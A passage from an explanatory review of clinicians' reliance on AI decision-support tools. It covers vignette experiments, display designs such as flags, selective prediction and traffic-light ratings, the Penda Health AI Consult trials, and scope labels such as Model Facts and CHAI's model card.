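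The study selected difficult cases and didn't let doctors consult their usual references, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would in a clinic. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Consultations with the assistant also took about 11% longer.

### When the advice is good

In an earlier trial, doctors readily accepted a language model's help (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*). Fifty American doctors watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and answered four questions about the patient's risk and treatment. They could use any ordinary reference. They then saw GPT-4's prepared answers to the first two questions, asked it the other two themselves, and could change their own answers.

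Half of the doctors saw a White man as the patient and half saw a Black woman, both following the same script. According to the 2023 preprint *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. Both gains equal about 0.7 more correct answers out of four, so the gap between the two patients stayed about the same. The researchers couldn't explain why doctors did better with the woman, the reverse of what an earlier study with the same videos had found.

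Those doctors were more willing to change their first answers than the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study. But everyone in the chest-pain trial saw the AI's advice, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the questions. The trial also used only one case, so it can't show whether the doctors would have switched just as readily if GPT-4 had been wrong.

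However, access to a good model doesn't always help doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. The doctors with GPT-4 did not reason significantly better, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources (plausible range 2 to 30).

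This looks like underreliance, though the doctors may never have seen the answers that the model produced alone. A doctor who asks only about one symptom gets a narrow reply, and she can't disregard a diagnosis that the reply leaves out. Doctors did benefit in Everett and colleagues' later trial, where the software analysed the whole case. The Spanish simulation gives a clearer example of underreliance. The assistant displayed the correct diagnosis as its main suggestion in 89 consultations, and doctors named something else as their first choice in 16 of them.

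Some writers conclude that supervision by doctors can make a good tool worse. A *JAMA* essay from August 2026, as described by Medical Economics, argues that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, cites two findings from the literature behind this argument. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that teaming people with a model improved results when the people were better at the task than the model, but not when the model was better. In 75% of studies of algorithmic advice, people were reluctant to follow the algorithm, and experts were the most reluctant.

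This happens in the first of the two invented hospitals, where doctors gained 4.3 points from the software but would have gained 7 by following it every time. That isn't yet a reason to remove them. On their own, they were wrong in 15% of all cases where the software was right, but they were also right in another 8% where it was wrong. If they accepted nine in ten of the software's corrections and kept half of their own correct answers, they would gain 15% × 0.9 − 8% × 0.5, or 9.5 points, which is more than the software would achieve alone. The argument against supervision therefore depends on whether doctors can learn to tell good advice from bad, and the experiments suggest that they now do so only moderately well.

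Most of the 106 experiments also may not have been about medicine. In medicine, the person supervising the tool often has information it lacks, and an experiment that gives both the same written case removes that advantage. The woman's daughter noticed that her mother was confused, but a written case would include this only if the researchers had put it there.

### What written cases leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or simulated cases. Researchers can show many doctors the same patient and give wrong advice without hurting anyone. But these studies can't establish how often AI tools mislead doctors in practice, because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong.

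Experiments in which the tool is often wrong could underestimate the harm from wrong advice as well as overestimate it. A doctor who sees a tool fail on several of her first few cases may start checking it. If the tool is wrong only once in 200 cases, she gets no early warning and may have stopped checking by the time it fails. The average harm per patient would then be lower than in the experiments, but she might be more likely to accept each error.

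Written cases also leave out most of what a doctor could use to catch a mistake. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study, 231 doctors judged 20 X-rays online and were told only the patient's age and main symptoms. Its stated limitations include the missing history, physical examination and laboratory tests, and the absence of real work pressure and conversation with the patient. Time pressure would probably make overreliance worse, as it seemed to for Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists. The other missing elements might protect the patient, because a doctor who has wrongly accepted "heart failure" from the software may change her mind when she listens to the patient's chest.

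An accuracy score also does not measure harm, because it covers only one answer at one moment. A doctor on a ward sees the patient again the next morning and can correct a diagnosis that no longer fits, but if she sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis, she may not get the chance to correct it.

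## How the display of an output changes its influence

Designers can change how readily clinicians follow an output by displaying it differently. An ideal display would lead a doctor to accept more of the advice that corrects her and less of the advice that misleads her, but many displays seem to strengthen or weaken the influence of both. When Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists answer before seeing the AI's results, for example, both good and bad advice had less influence on them. A display that weakens the influence of all advice equally improves accuracy only where the tool was making clinicians less accurate.

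### A recommendation or a flag

A tool can recommend an action or only describe the situation. For the woman who fell, the screen could show "take blood cultures" or "raised risk of sepsis". The second message leaves the doctor to decide what to do, and she may decide that a head scan is more urgent.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam et al., 2022) compared advice worded as a recommendation with advice worded as a descriptive flag, in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read about mental health emergencies and chose whether to call for medical help or the police. One group received no advice. The other four received advice from either a biased or an unbiased model, in one of the two wordings.

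Without advice, participants' choices showed no bias. The biased model's recommendations led both clinicians and non-experts to choose to call the police more often when the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man. When the biased advice came as a flag, their choices remained unbiased. One plausible reason is that people who see a flag still apply their own rule about when to call the police, whereas a recommendation already reflects the model's rule.

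The experiment provides less evidence about what is lost by using flags when the advice is good. Participants had no measurable bias for a fair model to correct, so using a flag couldn't reduce that benefit. In MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam cautions that people in general may still be biased, and that the experiment's way of conveying race and religion was evidently too weak to reveal it. If clinicians are biased and the model isn't, a flag might leave their bias uncorrected.

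An output that is easy to ignore can lose most of its influence, as the side panel did in Walsh and colleagues' trial of suicide-risk warnings. The panel and the pop-up differed in how much they interrupted clinicians, not in whether they gave an order, but the same trade-off probably applies to wording. A direct recommendation makes most sense when the right action is urgent and rarely disputed, such as giving oxygen to a child whose blood oxygen is low.

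### Numbers, categories and context

A category is quick to read, but where its boundary falls can also influence the clinician. The red triangles in the veterinary study seem to have had this effect for findings just above the threshold. A plain number avoids this problem but requires the clinician to know what counts as high.

*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2023) reviewed 104 AI products for medical imaging that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Most gave a yes-or-no output, largely because 59% of the products only flagged scans for a radiologist to read sooner. Among the rest, numerical scores were about three times as common as categories such as "low", "medium" and "high".

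A display can also add context to a number. The woman's 4% could appear next to the hospital's average of, say, 3%, or next to her own figure of 1% that morning. The first comparison makes her look ordinary, while the second suggests she is getting worse. Both are accurate, so choosing the context takes the same kind of judgement as choosing which facts go into a summary.

There is little evidence that showing results in context improves judgement. In a small 2018 experiment, patients reading laboratory results recognised 14 of 20 high-risk scenarios when the display gave context and 11 of 20 when it was plain, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grouping the results didn't help, and the patients recognised only five or six of the 20 medium-risk scenarios in any format. Clinicians might do better.

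### Explanations that show where but not why

In the 2023 experiment with deliberately biased models, showing clinicians an image of what the model had relied on did not clearly reduce the harm. Explanations could in principle help clinicians tell good advice from bad, which a flag can't do, because a doctor who sees that a model relied on something irrelevant can reject its prediction.

Highlighting the part of an image that a model relied on can fail to expose faulty reasoning, partly because it shows where the model found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence. If a model predicts heart failure for every heavy patient and highlights the heart, the highlight seems reassuring because a doctor would look there too, even though the reasoning is wrong. The model that treated old age as a sign of pneumonia was easier to catch because it highlighted bones, yet some clinicians still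 accepted its answer. To reject it, they had to notice the odd highlight and also treat it as a reason to doubt the prediction.

An explanation is more helpful the more it differs between correct and wrong predictions. Suppose the highlight falls on the lungs in 90% of correct pneumonia predictions and 80% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, so a highlight on the lungs should barely raise the clinician's confidence. A highlight somewhere else has a ratio of 10/20, or 0.5, which halves the odds that the prediction is right. The explanation is therefore more useful for raising doubts than for settling them, although clinicians may well use it mainly to reassure themselves.

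Most of the products that McNamara and colleagues reviewed gave no explanation. Those that did usually marked a location, for example with a box or a heat map. Five products described a finding in words, five measured it, and one showed similar images from earlier patients.

None offered a *counterfactual* explanation, which shows the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. For the biased heart-failure model, this might be a drop in body mass index from 30 to 29, with everything else unchanged. That would expose the faulty rule much more directly than highlighting the heart, though a doctor would still need time to read the explanation and the confidence to act on it.

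### What a blank means to a clinician

If clinicians can't reliably spot wrong predictions, the software could be designed to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Engineers call this *selective prediction*. They have usually estimated its benefits by assuming that a clinician who gets no prediction decides as she would without any AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Like the group's 2023 experiment, it used written cases of acute respiratory failure with three possible causes. A patient could have any combination of them, and each had its own treatment. Clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with AI. For 125 of the clinicians, the software showed every prediction. For the other 134, it replaced doubtful predictions with the message "the model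 defers to you".

The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. They also hid a few correct ones, about 11% of the total hidden, because a real system would make mistakes. The results below cover only the predictions that the system had picked out as doubtful:

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
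| Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left out a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The rows come from separate statistical models, so their estimates aren't exactly consistent, and the plausible ranges are wide. Jabbour and colleagues also compared each AI group with the unaided cases instead of with each other, so the five-point gain from hiding predictions is uncertain.

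Hiding doubtful predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its level without AI, but clinicians left out needed treatments about as often as when they saw wrong advice. Hiding these predictions therefore looks better than showing them in a hospital that already uses such a tool, but introducing a tool with this feature in a hospital that has none could lead to more undertreatment, which may be the more dangerous mistake in these patients.

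Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the disease was absent. Everyone in that group had first ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have kept this in mind. The predictions still on the screen may also have made those diseases seem more likely. If the software shows "pneumonia: likely" and defers on heart failure, the doctor already has one explanation for the breathlessness and may not look for another, even though the patient can have both.

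In a real system, a blank could mean that a patient is more likely than average to have the disease, the opposite of what these clinicians seem to have inferred. No one can tell in advance which predictions are wrong, so a real system would probably hide the uncertain ones. Suppose 20% of patients have heart failure and the software hides any estimate between 40% and 60%. If its estimates are well calibrated, a patient with a blank has roughly a 50% chance of heart failure, more than twice the average, so the doctor should look harder for it.

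Experience with AI might reduce these omissions. When predictions were hidden, the rate of omitted treatments was 13 points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and 2 points higher among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study wasn't designed to compare such groups. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the software deferred. They always saw the unaided cases first, so tiredness could explain some of the differences between those cases and the later ones.

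### A traffic light for the advice

A display can show doubtful advice with a warning instead of hiding it. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* argued for research into interface features that nudge users to use AI more critically, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one such design in 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious, deliberate errors.

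Doctors who saw ChatGPT's recommendations alongside information about its accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw only the recommendations (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The display gave ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each case's rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

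In the same group's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by about 14 points, so a gain of 7 or 8 points would undo about half of that loss, if the two trials are comparable. But doctors saw the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The benchmark figure alone could even have lowered scores, because half of these cases contained errors, far more than a good model's benchmark score would suggest.

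The case ratings help only if they are low when the advice is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice in 20 of 100 cases, and a doctor who sees no ratings accepts it in 10 of those 20. When a traffic light shows low ratings as red and high ratings as green, she checks the red cases carefully and accepts only 10% of the wrong advice in them, but she checks the green cases less carefully and accepts 80% of the wrong advice there.

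| Wrong advice marked red | Wrong advice marked green | Wrong advice she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | About 5 cases |
| 8 | 12 | About 10 cases |

In the second row, the light gives her no protection. She would also waste time on good advice marked red and reject some of it.

Other models can probably detect errors that researchers plant in ChatGPT's answers more easily than errors ChatGPT makes itself, because models that learned from similar texts may well make those errors too. In Nadkarni and Omar's study, one vivid detail often led different models to the same wrong diagnosis. An average of three models could give such an answer a green light.

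The 7.6-point gain is an overall difference between the groups, so it doesn't show how doctors performed when the colour was wrong. A follow-up could include cases with bad advice marked green and good advice marked red, and report the results for those cases separately.

### Speaking up only when needed

AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, uses colours to rate the clinician's work instead of the software's. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. An early version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

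The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o reviews the record so far. The result appears in one of three forms:

- **Green:** a tick, meaning that the model found nothing of concern.
- **Yellow:** a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up that she must read and acknowledge before she continues. She can still keep her original decision.

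*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In testing, checks that ran when the patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because clinicians had already explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it. Red alerts for gaps in the patient's history appeared so often that Penda had to relax the threshold. The first design also had no green tick. Like the clinicians in the selective-prediction experiment, Penda's clinicians couldn't tell what a blank meant, and they kept waiting in case an alert was on its way.

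Another advantage of AI Consult's timing is that the clinician commits to her own answer before she sees the output. The eye doctors in Bach and colleagues' study thought this would be impractical, but with AI Consult it takes no extra work because the clinician has to write the notes anyway.

#### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the main period, from March to mid-April 2025, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult and treatment errors 13% less common. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 50% with it and 57% without. Errors in taking the history were 32% less common with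 the tool, and errors in choosing tests 10% less common.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several of its employees are co-authors. The raters didn't know which group each visit was from, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced the results, but the company still had an interest in the outcome.

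The raters judged written notes, and by the end clinicians with AI Consult were writing longer ones, about 600 characters against 490. A clinician may have asked the same questions as before but recorded more of the answers because the tool prompted her to. This could explain part of the large improvement in histories, but it is less likely to explain why Korom and colleagues also found fewer wrong medicines. The raters also often disagreed, and their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only modestly better than chance.

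The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Most of the difference came from visits with many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time on the tool's feedback.

#### The display and the coaching

Displaying the results alone seems to have had little effect in the first month. Clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software ran without showing its results. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance.

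Penda then started coaching clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. By then Penda had also sped up the software and adjusted its prompts, so the improvement can't all be credited to the coaching.

Ranking clinicians by their unresolved alerts rewards them for resolving alerts, whether or not the alerts are right. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after writing that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. In such a case, a clinician who wants a good ranking has a reason to change a sound decision.

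#### What a green tick is worth

Korom and colleagues also checked how often the raters found errors in visits that ended with each colour:

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |

The colours were informative for diagnosis and treatment, but almost uninformative for the choice of tests. Raters found errors in a third of the treatment plans with a green tick, so a clinician who took the tick as approval would often be wrong.

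Some of those green ticks may reflect the clinician's own opinion, because AI Consult receives her diagnosis before assessing it. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was among the models most affected by a doctor's flawed opinion. A tool that made its own diagnosis from the history and test results before comparing it with hers might agree with her mistakes less often. The second analysis would take longer, though, and Penda chose a fast model so that feedback would arrive in time to be useful.

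#### Harmful advice

Korom and colleagues report that no patient safety report showed AI Consult's advice actively causing harm. But there were only 12 reports in ten weeks, and they depend on staff noticing and reporting problems. In three of the seven reports from the AI group, the tool had given a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm. One of these involved a baby with low blood oxygen who died early in the study, when red alerts weren't reliably visible.

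A separate review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), found more problems with advice from July to September 2024, before the redesign. Doctors examined 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). The clinicians' final notes included 67 of those recommendations. In 118 encounters, however, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was gone from the final version.

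Penda's own audit of the early version had found no unsafe advice in 100 cases. At a rate of 7.8%, about eight of those cases would have contained some. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but the reviewers probably also had different standards for what counts as harmful.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

A later trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial.

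The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, plausible range 0.55 to 1.08). One likely reason for the reversal is that the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, so any difference between clinics would distort the raw comparison.

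The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was ambitious for a tool that gives advice. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have used AI Consult during that study and kept what they learned, which would make the groups more alike.

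The notes improved, as in the earlier study. Doctors reviewed 2,000 of them and found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often in the AI group. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Antibiotic spending per patient was about 15 US cents lower with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents. But antibiotic prescribing for patients with a fever did not clearly change, and neither did the management of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

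Patients' reactions may be a poor guide to whether their treatment was right. In the earlier study, patients who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the unsuitable medicines.

The trial added no incentives for clinicians to follow red alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the experts considered their response justified in only 28% of cases. Underreliance was therefore much more common than overreliance, even though clinicians had to acknowledge a pop-up. Stronger pressure to comply would probably lead clinicians to follow more of the good advice, but also more of the 4% that the experts judged unsafe or inappropriate.

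## Labels that state what a tool covers and leaves out

An accurate output can still mislead a clinician who thinks it covers more than it does. The green "low risk" label for the 79-year-old woman who fell referred only to sepsis, and the score behind it did not account for her confusion. A *scope label* is a statement, shown with a tool or its output, of what the tool is for, what information it uses and what it does not cover. This safeguard is easy to add because it needs no change to the model, but there is little evidence that it changes what clinicians do.

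### Where to put the statement

A developer can put a scope statement in the tool's documentation, on the screen beside every output, or in a notice that appears only for certain patients.

Documentation has room for details such as which hospitals supplied the data and how well the tool performed in each age group. Its most likely readers are the people choosing a tool for the hospital. A doctor on a night shift would have to suspect that the tool had a limit worth looking up, then leave the patient's record to find it.

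A label beside every output reaches the clinician when she needs it, but it has room for only a sentence or two. Since the label is the same for every patient, she may well stop noticing it.

A notice can avoid this by appearing only when something in the patient's record makes the output doubtful, such as a missing input. For example, software could show Epic's advice to disregard an early sepsis score only when the score lacks a blood count. If a model treats a blank for oxygen delivery as room air, a notice reading "oxygen not charted, room air assumed" would let a nurse correct the record in seconds. The same method works for groups the tool wasn't tested on, if the record shows who belongs to them.

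But software can only react to what is in the record. It can detect a missing blood count because it is programmed to check for one, but it can't detect that the woman's daughter noticed something. Only a permanent line on the screen can remind the nurse that such observations don't count towards the score. A warning about missing data also has to be fairly rare. If most patients have no oxygen reading, most screens will carry the warning, and it will be as easy to ignore as a permanent one.

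### A tool for after treatment, used to choose treatment

INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool, estimates the risk over time that breast cancer will return or spread after patients complete treatment intended to cure it. Mingels (2026) reports in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* that other researchers used it for decisions about primary therapy, the main treatment that patients should have completed before the tool is applied. This led to inadequate treatment recommendations.

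Doctors can easily mistake a model that predicts recurrence for one that compares treatments, because they also want to know how likely the cancer is to return when they choose a treatment. A model built on treated patients reflects what happened under the treatments their doctors chose. If doctors gave the strongest treatment to the women with the most dangerous cancers, those women could still have more recurrences than other patients, and the treatment could look useless or harmful in the data.

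In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Those with asthma had died less often because hospitals sent them to intensive care. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) point out that a hospital using such a model to decide who needs less care could withhold the treatment that had kept those patients alive.

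A label might have prevented the misuse of INFLUENCE, but the case doesn't prove that it would have. A stronger safeguard would be to require the date treatment ended before such a tool shows a risk. A doctor whose patient hasn't started treatment would have no date to enter, and would discover the problem without reading a label.

### The Model Facts label

Sendak and colleagues designed their label after a similar question came up about a model that predicted deaths in hospital. The developers and clinicians had agreed to use the model to prompt early conversations about patients' goals and palliative care. At a meeting about fitting it into daily work, someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. The team didn't see the danger until they thought of the asthma example.

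The result was a one-page label called Model Facts, based on product information for food, drugs and devices. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, the first label was for Duke's own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical contents for each section, using the woman's sepsis score.

| Section | Possible content for the invented sepsis score |
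|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | The score's name, this hospital, version 3 |
| Summary | Estimates the risk of sepsis in adults on general wards |
| Mechanism | Uses vital signs and laboratory values to give a chance of sepsis within 24 hours |
| Validation and performance | How many flagged patients at this hospital had sepsis and how many cases the score missed, with links to studies |
| Uses and directions | Which patients it is for, and what to do after a high score |
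| Warnings | Where and when not to use it |
| Other information | Links to publications and further details |

The locale matters because a label from one hospital can mislead doctors at another, where the same score may need a very different threshold. Sendak and colleagues therefore want each hospital to have its own label, record changes to it, and have a committee approve it, as hospitals do with drugs.

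An example label for a sepsis model has four main warnings. Clinicians should use the model only in settings where it has been evaluated. They should not use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. The model should not assign treatment automatically.

These warnings cover places, times and uses, but not which facts about the patient the model lacks. The woman is on an ordinary ward, has not had sepsis, and has a doctor who makes the treatment decisions. Her nurse could follow all four warnings and still not realise that the score does not take confusion into account.

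The example label also reports the AUROC, though Sendak and colleagues themselves say it gives no guidance to a clinician who has just received an alert. The label's figure for the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis is much closer to what that clinician wants to know.

### CHAI's model card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published a longer template, CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024). The draft from November 2024 has these fields:

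| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Heading | Name, developer, contact for questions and problems, release stage, release date, version, where the tool is available, regulatory approval, summary, keywords |
| Uses and directions | Intended use and workflow, intended users, how to use it, target patients, settings and uses that are out of scope |
| Warnings | Known risks and limitations, known biases or ethical issues, level of clinical risk |
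| AI system facts | Outcomes and outputs, type of model, any foundation model it uses, source of the input data, types of input and output data, description of the development data, steps to reduce bias, maintenance, security, ways of making the system understandable and accountable |
| Transparency information | Who funded it, third parties involved, people consulted |
| Key metrics | Results for usefulness, usability and efficacy; for fairness and equity; and for safety and reliability |
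| Resources | Evaluations, clinical trials, peer-reviewed papers, reimbursement, patient consent or disclosure, people consulted |

The "outcomes and outputs" field could expose a bad proxy. For the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, an accurate entry would have read "cost of care". A reader could then have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, but the entry would not have revealed the racial disparity.

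For each of the three kinds of metric, the developer gives the goal, the result, an interpretation, the type of test, the test data, and the validation process with a justification. The interpretation is useful because few doctors can tell what an AUROC of 0.84 means for a patient. But the metrics alone take up 18 entries, and a doctor is unlikely to read them between patients.

The card is better suited to a hospital comparing products, but even a hospital would find no field for relevant facts that the tool doesn't use. A developer could mention them under "known risks and limitations", but could also complete every field without doing so. A careful reader might work them out from the types of input data, but she would have to notice the omission herself, as she would with an AI summary that leaves out a drug.

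### Two sentences for the sepsis score

A label beside the woman's score could read:

> This tool estimates the chance of sepsis in the next 24 hours from recorded vital signs and laboratory results. It does not use new confusion, examination findings or reports from the patient or family, and does not assess other dangers such as bleeding.

Changing the green label from "low risk" to "low sepsis risk" is simpler and would also help, because the label would be harder to mistake for an assessment of the patient's overall risk.

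The label's second sentence has to be selective, because a score leaves out almost everything about a patient. The most useful omissions to name are common ones that could change the patient's care and that a clinician might expect the score to include. Confusion is an example. It can be a sign of sepsis, so a nurse could easily assume that a sepsis score includes it.

A label that names only some omissions can mislead. A doctor who sees that the score doesn't use confusion may assume it uses everything else important, such as the woman's blood-thinning drug. The label can give the doctor a reason to check the woman, but it can't show how much to adjust the 4%, because that depends on how informative confusion is in a patient with these readings.

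If the nurse recorded the confusion, a triggered notice could be more specific, such as "New confusion recorded at 15:10, not included in this score". This is harder to dismiss than a general sentence because it is about this patient and this afternoon. It would also give staff a small incentive to record what families tell them, which might counter the tendency to leave out observations that don't fit a low score.

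### What clinicians asked for

Mingels's study consisted of interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. All the clinicians worked in academic or specialist hospitals. They saw the same model described in three formats: Model Facts, a Model Card of the kind Google introduced for developers, and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist researchers use when they publish prediction models.

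Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, but found none of the three formats sufficient. They all saw the formats in the same order, and the layouts differed, so order and layout may partly explain the preference.

Most clinicians wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model trained only on patients at one stage of cancer would suit a patient at the next stage. Others wanted to see whom the data excluded, such as pregnant women, and where the data came from. They found the AUROC hard to apply and preferred to see false positives and false negatives, along with guidance on when a result was good enough to act on.

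Clinicians also wanted specific warnings, which developers may not be able to write alone. One AI expert said that someone without much clinical background would struggle to judge which of a tool's limits were critical. A developer might know that a tool doesn't consider a patient's confusion, but not know that nurses would expect it to.

An earlier American study, *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022), developed a product label through interviews with 46 clinicians, administrators, developers and other staff at one academic medical centre. The label was for an invented model that would help decide which hepatitis C patients received treatment first. The interviewees wanted four kinds of information:

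- who had developed the model and who else used it
- how it worked and what data it came from
- whether other experts had reviewed it, and when it was last updated
- which groups of patients it had been validated on

Many clinicians said they had no time to judge the statistical methods, so they looked for approval from institutions they trusted. This shortcut is reasonable, but it would have favoured the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted before the Michigan researchers found how many cases of sepsis it missed. The size of its training data would also have reassured the Dutch clinician who wanted to know the number of patients to help judge a tool's reliability.

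In ten further interviews, experts on models, clinical care and health equity added two topics for the label to cover, the model's purpose and its relationship to existing inequality. A model that predicts who will become seriously ill from hepatitis C could help those patients get an expensive drug sooner, or help an insurer restrict who gets it. The model would be equally accurate in both cases. The clinicians and administrators had mentioned bias, but it was not among their main priorities, so a label based only on their requests could have left these topics out.

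The Dutch clinicians wanted more detail about training data but said that they and their colleagues lacked time to read. They proposed a short statement, with more detail available on request. This would suit both doctors who have only a minute and those who want the full study, but the developer would decide what goes in the short version.

### Reading, understanding and deciding

A label can fail because doctors don't read it, misunderstand it, or understand it but don't change what they do. Suppose 60% of doctors read the line beside the sepsis score, 80% of those understand that the score leaves out confusion, and 30% of those examine a confused patient they would otherwise have left alone. The label then changes the care of about 14% of such patients (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3). Better wording could raise that to 18% at most, while getting every doctor to read the label would instead raise it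 to 24%.

The Dutch clinicians doubted that colleagues would read or remember disclaimers. They disagreed about pop-ups, which some thought people would dismiss out of habit. A scope label in a side panel may be as easy to ignore as the suicide-risk warnings in Walsh and colleagues' trial, but clinicians would soon find it unbearable to be interrupted by a label for every score.

Readers can fail to understand even a short text. Mingels cites an earlier study in which people did not understand the performance table in Model Facts. Readers can also understand an explanation and then forget it. This may have happened in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, where clinicians were told what a hidden prediction meant.

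The last step is the hardest to measure because a label can change decisions without improving them. For example, a label that made doctors ignore the sepsis score altogether would change many decisions and harm some patients.

### Three experiments with warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested whether a warning at the start of a task makes people follow wrong advice less often. The first experiment had 175 university students, and the next two had 198 and 243 people recruited online. None of the groups was made up of clinicians.

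Participants imagined diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. They decided which colour was more common in each picture. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures, and it was wrong on all ten with one particular mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. The researchers then switched the AI off and gave participants 25 more pictures to see whether they would keep making its mistake.

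In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. In the second and third experiments, one group read that AI can reduce human error but can also be biased and make mistakes, while another read only the part about reducing error. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but got no help from the AI.

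| Errors on the mix of colours the AI got wrong | AI on | AI off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2:** warned | About 17% | About 14% |
| Not warned | About 30% | About 28% |
| **Experiment 3:** warned | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Warned, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

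The second experiment gives the clearest support for a warning. The third experiment repeated the second with more people, but the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was on. Both groups with the AI made far more errors on these pictures than the group without it.

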